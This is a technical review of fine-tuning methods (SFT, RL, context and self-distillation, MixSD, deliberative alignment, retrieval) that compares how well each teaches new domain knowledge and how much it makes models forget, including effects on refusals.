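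In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report that an RL-trained model kept more of its old abilities than an SFT model despite a larger KL divergence. This is a weak counterexample because they measured the divergence on the old tasks rather than the new one, began RL from the SFT model, and studied only one model.

### Whether wrong answers protect the model

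RL differs from SFT in two ways that could explain its smaller losses. The model writes its own answers, and training makes the wrong ones less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the second explanation to *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025). In that paper, Lai, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. By the end, accuracy on each set had fallen from its peak by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO. On the MMLU-Pro exam, SFT lowered the score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it to 48.3%.

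Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two differences separately on the chemistry questions. Besides GRPO and ordinary SFT, they ran a method that samples the model's own answers but trains only on the right ones, and SimPO, which trains on both right and wrong answers from outside sources. The first method caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while SimPO caused about as much as SFT. Training on the model's own answers therefore greatly reduced forgetting, and including wrong answers made little difference.

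Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare each reward with a group average. After training on general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 38.5 points on other tasks with SFT and nothing with REINFORCE or GRPO. REINFORCE was sometimes less effective at teaching the new task. It raised the score on an arithmetic puzzle by 7.5 points, compared with 60.4 for GRPO.

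In the June 2026 version of their paper, Lai and colleagues give a different explanation. GRPO skips questions whose rollouts all earn the same reward, whereas SFT pushes the model toward the target answer however hard the question is. The experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues only partly rules out this explanation, because a model that trains on its own right answers also skips every question it can't solve. Lai and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times as high for SFT as for RL, which could account for some of the gap.

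### How a teacher's wording can cause errors

Training on correct answers can make a model wrong about something it used to know. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism for this, using a simple mathematical model of classification. In this setup, every question has one right answer, which the language model can word in several ways, such as "4", "four" or "The answer is 4". The teacher who supplies the SFT data always gives the right answer but may prefer certain wordings.

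Liang and colleagues split each update into a part that affects which answer the model gives and a part that affects how it words that answer. For a given question, SFT and RL change the first part in the same direction. They differ in the second. RL rewards every right wording equally, so a model with no preferred wording doesn't acquire one. SFT teaches the teacher's preference. Apart from a component along the direction that separates the two possible answers, the average SFT step changes the weights for wording a by

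(η/2) (ρ(a) − 1/M) μ,

where η is the learning rate, ρ(a) is how often the teacher uses that wording, M is the number of wordings, and μ is the average of the lists of numbers that represent the new task's questions. If a teacher uses one of two wordings 90% of the time, the middle factor is 0.4 for that wording and −0.4 for the other. An old question that resembles the new ones then gives higher scores to the teacher's favourite wordings, including the favourite wording of the wrong answer, which may come out on top.

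The formula also shows when RL loses this advantage. The middle factor is zero if the teacher uses all wordings equally, and μ is zero if the new questions average out to zero. In simulations of eight successive tasks, the gap between SFT and RL disappeared in both cases when each update averaged over thousands of questions. With only 25 questions per task, SFT still made more errors. The model is far simpler than a language model, but it suggests that a laboratory should vary the wording of its target answers.

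RL can also appear safer because a theory gives it a better target. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, treat a model's output as a mixture, with a share β of old behaviour and 1 − β of new. If the two kinds don't overlap and the model can already produce both, SFT on new examples alone minimises

log(1/(1 − β)).

This is smallest at β = 0, so the old behaviour disappears. Their version of RL aims at a mixture that keeps a share α of the old behaviour, and it minimises

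β log(β/α) + (1 − β) log((1 − β)/(1 − α)),

which is smallest at β = α. Liang and colleagues point out that this comparison depends on the target distributions as well as the objectives, since only the RL target includes old behaviour. When Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan give SFT a training set in which a share λ of the examples show the old behaviour, SFT keeps exactly that share.

### Similar gains with less forgetting

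The most direct challenge to the view that SFT must cause forgetting is *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* by Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), who trained Qwen2.5-7B with many combinations of learning rate and batch size. The settings with the best overall result, counting both gains on chemistry and losses on other abilities, raised the chemistry score by 34.6 points and lowered the average for other abilities by only 1.4. Developers usually choose the settings with the best score on the new task. Here, that would have added 2.2 points on chemistry but taken a further 7.1 points off the average for other abilities.

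Joshi and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge, the case in which Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting. With different settings, SFT matched GRPO's gain with essentially no loss on other tasks. Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate for SFT on the model's own answers, but the model learned too little, even with more passes through the data. A smaller batch may explain the difference, because it gives the model more small updates per pass.

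Legal questions from the American bar exam were an exception. The best-balanced SFT run gained 23.3 points on them but lost 9.9 elsewhere. When Joshi and colleagues capped that loss at 3 points, the gain fell to 7.3. Self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own answers with the help of worked examples, gained 18.5 points within the same limit. Careful training settings therefore remove much, but not all, of the forgetting blamed on SFT. This doesn't contradict *RL's Razor*, since Shenfeld and colleagues also searched over learning rates and batch sizes.

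One reason to use a low learning rate is that unfamiliar material produces large updates. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives an upper bound on how much a model can forget in one step, proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the training loss. At a given learning rate, the bound is twice as high at a loss of 4 as at a loss of 1. The paper's method therefore starts with a low learning rate and raises it as the loss falls. This would suit a rule like the potassium limit, where the model initially gives the right number a very low probability.

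How much a model forgets also depends on the source of its training answers. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model and a Gemma model both went through SFT on answers from a larger Qwen model, and the Gemma model got worse at a much broader range of tasks. The paper attributes this to the answers being closer to what the smaller Qwen model would have written.

### Refusals and ordinary conversation

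Training on a harmless subject can weaken a model's refusals, as Ren and colleagues found with long SFT on mathematics. Joshi and colleagues tested nine kinds of ability after training on chemistry, tool use or law. Most of the forgetting was in coding, mathematics, following instructions, refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense fell much less. The abilities that suffered all require the model to write its own response, so the model may still have the underlying knowledge but have lost the habit of responding properly.

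Chen and colleagues found equally large changes in ordinary conversation. They measured how often a model's replies beat those of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat. The percentages were:

| Training task | Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | Llama-3.1-8B, RL | Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | Qwen2.5-7B, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 41.6 | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Following instructions | 23.5 | 43.1 | 22.5 | 35.2 |
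| General knowledge | 11.6 | 41.2 | 19.9 | 36.0 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 0.0 | 42.0 | 0.4 | 34.6 |

After SFT on arithmetic puzzles, the models almost never won in conversation comparisons. They may have been treating every message as a puzzle, though the scores can't confirm that. RL on the same puzzles left conversational ability nearly unchanged. Chen and colleagues also included refusal and jailbreak tests when measuring forgetting, and found little forgetting after RL. However, they reported only averages, so a drop on one test might not be visible.

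A laboratory should therefore test refusals directly, even if its training data contain nothing dangerous. It may not need many tests, since Joshi and colleagues arrived at the same settings using three (general knowledge, mathematics and refusals) as they did using all nine.

### General data, KL penalties and LoRA

Under the mixture theory, the remedy for forgetting in SFT is replay, which means mixing in examples of earlier tasks. When Lai and colleagues used 25% replay in a sequence of three tasks, the average drop from each task's peak shrank from 4.4 points to 2.8, compared with 0.4 for GRPO without replay. Replay also lowered average accuracy slightly, from 70.5% to 69.9%. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that small English models trained on Spanish with replay could use a high learning rate and learn much faster, without the forgetting that usually follows.

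A KL penalty seems less effective at preventing forgetting than *RL's Razor* would suggest. Chen and colleagues could usually remove it from RL without increasing forgetting, except with Llama models trained to follow instructions. Lai and colleagues also found similar accuracy on the training tasks without it, but training became unstable and they had to restart it several times. On a test of whether the model describes objects that are not in an image, removing the penalty lowered the score from 88.5% to 74.2% when the model reasoned before answering.

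In *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a KL penalty did even less to limit the losses from SFT. RL had raised a model's average score on five mathematics tests from 34.0% to 49.4%. SFT afterwards lowered it to 37.4% without the penalty and 38.3% with it.

LoRA limits how far training can change the weights, so the model should forget less but also learn less. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) reports both effects. Joshi and colleagues leave open how LoRA compares with full fine-tuning once a developer has tuned both to preserve old abilities. With LoRA, the laboratory can also switch off the added weights for unrelated work and get the original model back. This doesn't help with a request that needs both the new knowledge and the old abilities, such as a tactful letter about a potassium result.

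SFT can also use the model's own answers. Chen and colleagues found that it caused little or no forgetting when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass and was trained only on the correct ones. This would be very slow for the potassium rule unless the rule were in the prompt.

For an invented rule, the laboratory will probably start with SFT on varied answers, some general data and a low learning rate. Joshi and colleagues describe a way to choose the rate that took four training runs per task instead of 21. The developer starts with the smallest batch size and a medium learning rate, moves to a lower rate if other abilities fall by more than 2 points, and otherwise tries a higher one. This method found the best settings for chemistry and tool use, and on the bar exam it came within 2.7 points of the best combined score.

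## How prompted knowledge can be moved into the weights

A model with the potassium rule in its prompt can answer questions about old samples correctly. The laboratory can then train the same model to give those answers without the rule. This method, called context distillation, doesn't require anyone to write target answers by hand. Because the model trains on its own predictions, it should also forget less than it would with SFT on a biochemist's answers.

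### Context distillation on the potassium rule

Context distillation uses one model in two roles. The teacher receives the question x together with the rule c, and the student receives only the question. The laboratory first collects many questions about potassium, with varied values, times and wording but no answers. For each question, either the teacher or the student writes an answer y. The training program then runs both over that answer, compares their predictions at every token, and adjusts the student's weights θ to

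minimise KL( p(· | x, c, y_<t; θ₀) ‖ p(· | x, y_<t; θ) ), averaged over the positions t.

Here y_<t is the part of the answer before position t, the dot stands for every possible next token, and θ₀ are the teacher's weights, which stay fixed in the simplest version.

Suppose the question is about a result of 6.4 from a sample that is five and a half hours old. At the first token, the teacher gives "Repeat" a probability of 0.98 and "Report" 0.02, while the student gives them 0.10 and 0.90. The loss at this position is 2.16. The update has the same form as in SFT, but uses the teacher's probabilities instead of 1 for the target token and 0 for all others. The upward push on "Repeat" is therefore 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88. The difference from SFT matters more where several words would do. If the teacher gives "test" 0.6 and "sample" 0.4, the student's probabilities can settle at those values, whereas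 SFT would keep pushing the probability of the word in the target answer toward 1.

Training is off-policy if the teacher writes the answers. These answers will often mention 6.1 and four hours, so the student is trained to produce both numbers. But it is trained only to continue good answers, and on its own it may start badly and have to continue from there. On-policy training avoids this mismatch, because the student writes the answers and the teacher only supplies predictions. The student can also learn "6.1" without sampling it, which it couldn't do in GRPO. If it writes "because the limit is", training on the teacher's prediction for the next token directly raises the student's probability of "6.1". However, a student without the rule may never write those words.

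*Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2026) traces the method to 2021 work by Askell and colleagues, who wanted to keep the good behaviour that a long prompt produced without using up the short contexts of the time. In 2022, Snell and colleagues extended it to prompts with instructions, solved examples and written reasoning. Both groups kept the teacher fixed and used no reward.

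### Self-distillation fine-tuning

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) proposed an on-policy version called self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). The teacher's prompt contains an expert's answer to the question, called a demonstration, and an instruction to write a new answer in its own words. The student answers without the demonstration, and training moves its predictions toward the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. A frozen teacher gave worse results because it did not improve along with the student, and a teacher with the student's current weights made training unstable.

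Shenfeld and colleagues show that this is a form of RL in which no one has to write the reward. They start from RL with a KL penalty of strength β, measured from the current model p_k. The best policy is known to be

p*(y | x) ∝ p_k(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β),

and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β [log p*(y | x) − log p_k(y | x)] + a constant.

Normally the developer knows r and has to search for p*. Shenfeld and colleagues have no r, but they assume that the model with the demonstration d in its prompt is already close to p*. Leaving out β and the constant, which don't affect which policy is best, they get

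r(x, y) = log p(y | x, d) − log p_k(y | x).

The reward for an answer is positive if the demonstration makes that answer more likely. With the probabilities above, the reward is log(0.98/0.10) = 2.28 for "Repeat" and log(0.02/0.90) = −3.81 for "Report". The student's average reward is 0.10 × 2.28 − 0.90 × 3.81 = −3.20, which equals −KL(student ‖ teacher). Raising the reward therefore brings the student closer to the teacher. In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues minimised KL(teacher ‖ student), which worked better, so the derivation explains the idea more than the exact algorithm.

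The researchers checked this assumption on questions where a model must pick the right software tool. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of these without demonstrations and 100% with them. The improvement is weak evidence by itself because the demonstration contains the solution, but the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's answers and found sound reasoning in all of them. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT. This distance helps to predict forgetting.

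To test the method on new facts, they collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters of 2025, such as the Myanmar earthquake and Hurricane Melissa, which happened after the model's training data ended. The articles come to about 200,000 tokens. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers about them, which made an SFT dataset about five times as long. The indirect questions, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025, depend on the articles without referring to them. The percentages of correct answers were:

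| Method | All details right | Right, possibly incomplete | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval, always with the right article | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| Continued pretraining | 9 | 37 | 7 |
| SFT | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| SDFT | 89 | 100 | 98 |

After SDFT, a model with no article in its prompt scored nearly as well as one with retrieval that never fails. Much of SDFT's advantage over SFT probably came from the article, though. The SDFT teacher had both the article and the answer in its prompt, whereas SFT used only the questions and answers. When the teacher had only the article, SDFT's strict score fell from 89% to 75%. When it had only the answer, the score was lower still, and worse than SFT's with the same answers.

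SDFT also taught skills better than SFT, with less forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on chemistry, tool use and medicine in turn, it kept each skill while learning the next under SDFT, but lost its earlier gains under SFT. SDFT is also useful when the expert gives answers without reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 31.2% on medical questions before training, 23.5% after SFT on short answers and 43.7% after SDFT. SFT cut its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273, while SDFT cut it to 4,180.

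SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long, because the student has to write an answer at every step. It also depends on how well the model uses its prompt. On chemistry questions, SDFT beat SFT by seven points in a model with 14 billion weights and by four in one with 7 billion, but did worse than SFT in one with 3 billion. The student can also pick up phrases that make sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text", even though the student is given no text. Shenfeld and colleagues mostly fixed this by ignoring the loss on the first few tokens.

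### Why SDFT barely learned the news

In October 2026, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, reported that SDFT hardly worked on new facts. They trained three models on questions about news from September 2025 and January 2026. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
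| None | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| SFT | 36.8 | 35.5 | 48.3 |
| SDFT | 10.3 | 7.8 | 5.8 |

SDFT kept more of the models' other abilities than SFT, but mainly because the models had learned so little. Zhu and colleagues attribute the poor learning to the student's early answers. A student that hasn't learned about an event generates a wrong account of it, and the teacher must then predict how that wrong account continues. If the laboratory's student generates "Report the result, since it is within the normal range for", the teacher can give the first word a low probability, but its later predictions will contain little information about 6.1 or four hours.

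The explanation is plausible, but the experiment probably exaggerates the problem. Zhu and colleagues gave the teacher only the answer, without the news article, which was the weakest set-up in the disasters experiment. They also gave every method the same number of passes through the data, although Shenfeld and colleagues had found that SDFT needs more passes than SFT. On four tasks that Llama could already partly do, their SDFT runs lowered Llama's average from 48.0% to 41.4%, which suggests that the settings did not suit SDFT.

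Others have since taught models new facts with on-policy self-distillation. In *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used it to teach a model with 4 billion weights facts from the disaster articles. *MIXSD* (2026) reports that three Qwen3 models, the smallest with 1.7 billion weights, memorised 99–100% of a set of invented facts this way. However, the test repeated the training questions, and each question had eight sampled answers.

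Talaei and colleagues found that on-policy training, in which the student writes the answers, was slow for much the same reason that Zhu and colleagues give. When the teacher wrote the answers instead, the model reached 78% on the disaster questions with about a fifth as many training tokens, though on-policy training ended with a higher score. On chemistry questions, the teacher and student differed 3.3 times as much in the first quarter of the student's answers as in the last. By the last quarter, the student had usually drifted into general remarks that needed no correction.

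### Three changes to the training answers

Three methods from 2026 try to get the new facts into the training answers without moving the student too far from its own way of writing. They differ in who writes the answer and in what the student has to match at each token:

| Method | Writer of the training answer | What the student has to match |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | An expert or another model | The token in the answer |
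| SDFT | The student | The teacher's probabilities |
| Gold-conditioned distillation | An expert or another model | The teacher's probabilities |
| MixSD | The original model, with and without the fact at random | The token in the answer |
| Speculative self-distillation | The student, with the teacher stepping in | The teacher's probabilities |

Zhu and colleagues' own remedy, gold-conditioned distillation, is the closest to SFT. It uses the dataset's correct answer y* and shows it to the teacher in full, with a request to repeat it. Training minimises

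KL( p(· | x, y*, y*_<t; teacher) ‖ p(· | x, y*_<t; θ) ), averaged over the positions t.

The teacher usually predicts the next word of y*, but gives some probability to words that would work as well, such as "mass" for "weight". At places in the tool-use data where the teacher's prediction was uncertain, the original model gave the dataset's token an average probability of 0.10. SFT raised this to 0.94 and gold-conditioned distillation raised it to 0.86. The method also avoids sampling answers, the step that takes the most compute in SDFT.

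It scored 38.0%, 38.8% and 45.8% on the news questions in the three models, slightly better than SFT in two and slightly worse in the third. It also reduced forgetting only a little. The average on five general tests was 0.5 points higher than after SFT for the first model, 0.3 lower for the second and 1.4 higher for Llama. Its clearest advantage was on tool use, where it beat SFT by one to eight points in all four models tested.

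MixSD does more to protect old abilities. It builds each training answer one token at a time from the original model. With probability 1 − λ the next token comes from the model with the new fact in its prompt, and with probability λ it comes from the model without the fact. Ordinary SFT on the finished answers follows. The table gives recall of the invented facts and the average on five general tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, all in percent:

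| Training | 1.7B: recall | 1.7B: general | 4B: recall | 4B: general | 8B: recall | 8B: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56.5 | 0 | 82.6 | 0 | 72.2 |
| SFT | 99 | 14.3 | 100 | 43.2 | 100 | 46.1 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 99 | 5.1 | 100 | 60.6 | 99 | 61.8 |
| MixSD, λ = 0.5 | 97 | 40.3 | 89 | 77.5 | 97 | 72.4 |

SFT severely damaged the smallest model's other abilities. After training on a larger set of invented facts, the model named invented people, places or organisations in about half of its wrong answers on a general-knowledge exam. It also lost most of its ability to use facts in its prompt. When the prompt contained the relevant facts among many others, the original model answered every question correctly, while the SFT model answered 9% correctly and the MixSD model 79%. A laboratory that fine-tunes a small model and then adds retrieval could have the same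 problem.

*MIXSD* also found that the size of the change in weights during training hardly predicted forgetting, with correlations between 0.02 and 0.34. A measure of whether the change fell on the weights that matter most for general tasks predicted it better, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.82.

Mixing is risky for the potassium rule because the model without the rule sometimes chooses the threshold that appears in the answer. With invented people, its wrong guesses vary, so the right name is still the most common. But if it wrote "6.5" 95% of the time, the training answers would give 6.1 and 6.5 almost equally often with λ = 0.5. With λ = 0.3, about 70% would give 6.1. The lower setting also worked in a test where new facts contradicted old ones, so it is safer for a laboratory whose limits differ from the textbooks'.

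In speculative self-distillation, the method of Talaei and colleagues, the student generates the text by default. At each position, the program computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that ranges from 0 to 0.69, between the student's and teacher's predictions. If the divergence exceeds a threshold, the teacher generates that token. In the earlier example, the divergence for "Repeat" and "Report" is 0.48, so with a threshold of 0.3, for example, the teacher would generate "Repeat" and the student would continue from there. The method becomes off-policy at a very low threshold and fully on-policy at one above 0.69. In one experiment, the teacher generated up to 43% of the tokens early in training and 1–5% by the end.

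On a fictional company's internal memo, the disaster articles and chemistry questions, models trained with the method scored within 1.4 points of those trained on-policy or slightly above them, with 38–69% fewer training tokens. Training on chemistry took about 130 minutes instead of 414, but required a second graphics processor to run the teacher alongside the student. In a test of forgetting, Qwen2.5-7B's average on six general tests fell by 1.4 points with the method, 4.5 with on-policy training and 6.6 with off-policy training. Nearly all of the lead over on-policy training came from the instruction-following test, where the model scored 66.8% with the method and 49.5% with on-policy training. The newer Qwen3-4B forgot little with any of the methods.

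No study has compared the three remedies on the same facts, and none of them has been tried on a model with more than 14 billion weights. For an invented rule, the differences between the remedies probably matter less than the fact that all three ensure some training answers contain the rule. The student's own answers may not contain it.

### Weights edited by hand

All these methods change the weights by gradient descent. Skianis and Likas, whose fixed update based on the implicit-update formula did poorly, also asked four leading models to edit a small model directly. Each editor received the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, 16 solved examples of a simple task such as translating a word or adding 7 to a number, and the exact format of the test. It could run code, read and overwrite any weight, and run the small model up to 50 times, but not train it. The aim was for the small model to do the task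 with no examples in its prompt. The average accuracy over six tasks, in percent, was:

| Method | Finished runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with the 16 examples | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| LoRA | 87.9 | 87.9 |
| Context distillation | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| Edit by Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5 | 89.7 |
| Edit by Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4 | 80.5 |
| Edit by Gemini 4 Argon | 93.0 | 87.6 |
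| Edit by GPT-6 Astra | 92.6 | 92.6 |

The editors usually measured the task vector that the examples produced and wrote it into the weights. In the edits that changed the fewest weights, they turned a few units of a feedforward layer into key-value entries. The key responded to the test format, which used the words "Input" and "Output", and the value added the task vector. The typical edit by Fable 5.1 changed 8,512 of the model's 494 million weights.

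The edits failed when the wording changed because the key responds to the format. With a question-and-answer wording, accuracy after Fable 5.1's edits fell to 13%, compared with 48% for a trained rank-1 update and 89% for prompting. In another experiment, Skianis and Likas showed GPT-6 Astra four wordings and told it that all four would count. Its average over the four rose from 32% to 78%, but it reached only 21% on five further wordings. The models fine-tuned on the 16 examples scored a similar 17–30% on those five, while prompting with examples in the new wording scored 80%. The failure therefore partly results from training on a single format, as with the invented biographies that had only one wording.

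The editors had also already learned French and the capitals of countries, an advantage they would lose on an invented rule. In about half of the runs they wrote extra examples, which sometimes covered nearly all of the hidden test questions. When Skianis and Likas allowed only the 16 given examples, Gemini's average fell to 85.8% and Astra's to 81.0%, compared with 86.5–88.2% for the trained methods. A few of the largest edits also badly damaged the small model's ability to predict ordinary text.

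### Deliberative alignment

Developers have combined prompting, SFT and RL to teach a written policy since at least 2024. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its first reasoning models, the o-series, its rules on which requests to refuse. The domain knowledge here was a set of safety policies, and the training had four steps:

1. OpenAI trained a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
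2. It put the relevant policy in the system prompt, collected the model's reasoning and answers to sensitive requests, and used a judge model that could read the policy to remove the poor ones.
3. It deleted the policy from the prompts and ran SFT on what was left. The reasoning cited the policy, so the model had to learn to recall the text as well as to apply it.
4. It ran RL, with the judge scoring new answers against the policy.

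The second and third steps are off-policy context distillation. OpenAI contrasts the method with earlier ones, including RL from human feedback, which use a policy only to label answers as good or bad, so the model has to work out the rules from the labels.

The resulting model, o1, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and other models of the time, while refusing fewer harmless requests. But o1 was also better at reasoning in general, so this comparison doesn't show how much the method itself contributed. The ablations, which test parts of the training separately, are more informative. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) report that SFT on the reasoning gave the model a strong initial tendency to reason from the policy, and that RL then refined this reasoning.

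Later work on open models has been less favourable. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, found that citing long written rules consistently made these models less helpful and only sometimes made them safer. Training on simpler rules with illustrative cases worked better. Jin and colleagues think a model can apply rules too rigidly when they are written like legal code. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) points to a different weakness, which is that SFT gives the text of the rules the same importance as the analysis that applies them. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that some unsafe behaviour from the original model survives the training.

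Many of these open versions take their reasoning from a larger or different model, which OpenAI did not do. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), safety data written by a model from another family could make a model safer but consistently made it worse at reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points on reasoning tests after training on data from a DeepSeek model of similar size. *ThinkSafe* therefore has each model write its own safety data.

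RL and distillation can also run at the same time. Dilkes and colleagues add general advice, such as to look for symmetry, to mathematics problems during RL so that the model tries approaches it would otherwise rarely sample. They reward correct answers and also train the model to reproduce them when the prompt doesn't include the advice. This improved accuracy by 5% over RL alone in a model with 1.7 billion weights. It did not improve accuracy in a model with 4 billion weights. Before training, the advice had not helped that model solve a wider range of problems.

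A laboratory could follow OpenAI's steps, using its manual instead of the safety policy. The teacher would read the potassium rule and write out its reasoning, including both limits, and the laboratory would delete the rule from the prompts before SFT. For the potassium decision, the checking program should replace the judge in filtering answers and in RL. If the teacher misread "older than four hours" as "four hours or older", a judge based on the same model might make the same mistake and approve the answers. Comments to doctors would still need a judge, and Jin and colleagues' results suggest including some graded examples with the written standards.

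## Comparisons on medical, scientific, legal and other specialised tasks

Most of the experiments so far used invented facts, puzzles or mathematics, which let researchers control what a model has to learn. Studies of specialised work are harder to interpret, and their results disagree. SFT beat RL on general science questions, RL beat SFT on legal translation, and a program that rewrites prompts beat RL on a mixed set of tasks. The results disagree partly because in many comparisons one method gets better data or more tuning than the others. The remaining disagreement may depend on how much of the necessary knowledge the model already had.

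### What a fair comparison holds equal

In a fair comparison, every method starts from the same model, uses the same expert material, is tuned with similar effort, and is tested on the same new questions.

Expert material is the hardest of these to equalise. SFT often uses full solutions from a stronger model, which contain much more information than the scores used in RL. A prompt may hold two examples while SFT uses thousands. A study can't remove these differences entirely, but it can include a version of SFT that uses only the material available to RL.

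*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, using the same problems for both. The fine-tuning results are from the best of nine configurations. The chance that a single sampled answer was right rose from 42.5% to 51–54% with fine-tuning and to 70–77% with GRPO, depending on the set of problems. GRPO made the model more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally, but did not increase the number of problems it could ever solve.

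Tuning effort also matters for prompts. In *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models*, Jullien, Valentino and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several small models to judge whether statements follow from clinical trial reports, using different styles of prompt. The choice of prompt alone accounted for up to 44% of the variation in scores. If researchers spend weeks tuning RL and a few minutes writing the prompt they compare it with, the result may reflect the difference in effort more than the difference between the methods.

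### All three methods on one task

Studies that run prompting, SFT and RL on the same specialised task are rare, particularly in finance and programming. One of the most complete is by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *X-REASONER*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and tested it on the health questions from MMLU-Pro:

| Method | What the model received | Accuracy (%) |
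|---|---|---|
| Prompting, direct answer | The question | 43.7 |
| Prompting, with reasoning | An instruction to reason first | 47.8 |
| SFT on answers | Right answers | 47.2 |
| SFT on reasoning | Solutions written by QwQ-32B, a larger model | 54.2 |
| RL (GRPO) | Rewards for right answers | 53.6 |

SFT on a larger model's reasoning did about as well as RL, and both beat prompting by about six points. But when SFT had only the right answers to learn from, as RL did, it scored no higher than the prompt that asked for reasoning. That version of SFT was also at a disadvantage in the test because it answered without reasoning, but SFT still seems to have depended heavily on the larger model's solutions.

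The result also depended on a technical fix. After SFT on reasoning, the model failed to stop in 17.3% of its responses to the health questions, and its accuracy was only 49.0%. Liu and colleagues raised the accuracy to 54.2% by forcing the model to finish once it reached a set length. Without the fix, RL would have led by almost five points.

Some of the improvement had little to do with medicine. SFT on general reasoning problems raised the score on the health questions to 50.4%, and RL on mathematics raised it to 50.3%. Each gain was about two-fifths of the gain from medical training. The study is also weak evidence on prompting as a way to supply knowledge, because the prompt contained no medical facts. Adding textbook pages to the prompt would have been a better test.

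Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Domain Knowledge in Multimodal Large Language Models through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, put domain knowledge in the prompt for a model that had to recognise what aerial and satellite images show. The prompt described general properties of these images, for example that rotating one doesn't change what it shows. A model with 3 billion weights averaged 16.0% accuracy over six datasets without this prompt and 15.9% with it. With eight labelled images per category, SFT raised accuracy to 25.5% and standard RL to 28.5%. A version of RL that also penalised the model for changing its answer when the image was rotated reached 32.3%.

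Cao and colleagues conclude that domain knowledge has to enter through training. However, the prompt did not include the labelled images that SFT and RL used, and a model can't learn what a particular category looks like from the fact that rotation doesn't matter. SFT on rotated copies of the labelled images would help to show whether the best result came from RL or from the added knowledge about rotation.

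In law, *LegalΔ* (2025) compares prompting, SFT, preference training and RL on the same Qwen2.5 models. Its RL models were first trained on 450 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, so they differ from the SFT models in data as well as method. *LexChain* (2025), a study of Chinese tort cases, is better designed for comparing prompting with SFT because it puts the same pattern of legal reasoning into the prompt in one condition and into the training answers in another. But it uses preference training instead of RL.

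### Retrieval, examples and fine-tuning

The comparison of retrieval and continued pretraining by Ovadia and colleagues in 2023 influenced much later thinking. They wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the models' training data ended. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama2 7B | Orca2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
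| None | 48.1 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| Retrieval | 87.5 | 58.5 | 87.6 |
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 50.4 | 21.9 | 51.1 |
| Continued pretraining with ten paraphrases | 58.8 | 39.2 | 56.6 |
| Paraphrases and retrieval | 83.0 | 52.0 | 82.6 |

Retrieval produced much higher scores than continued pretraining, and it worked better with the original models than with those given the extra training. Its lead was smaller on subjects covered in the models' original pretraining. On anatomy questions without examples in the prompt, for instance, Mistral scored 55.6% by itself, 57.0% after continued pretraining and 68.1% with retrieval.

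The news test suited retrieval unusually well because GPT-4 had written the questions from passages in the same collection that the program searched. The test also left out SFT on question-and-answer pairs, so it is good evidence that retrieval works better than training on raw text, but weaker evidence that it works better than fine-tuning in general.

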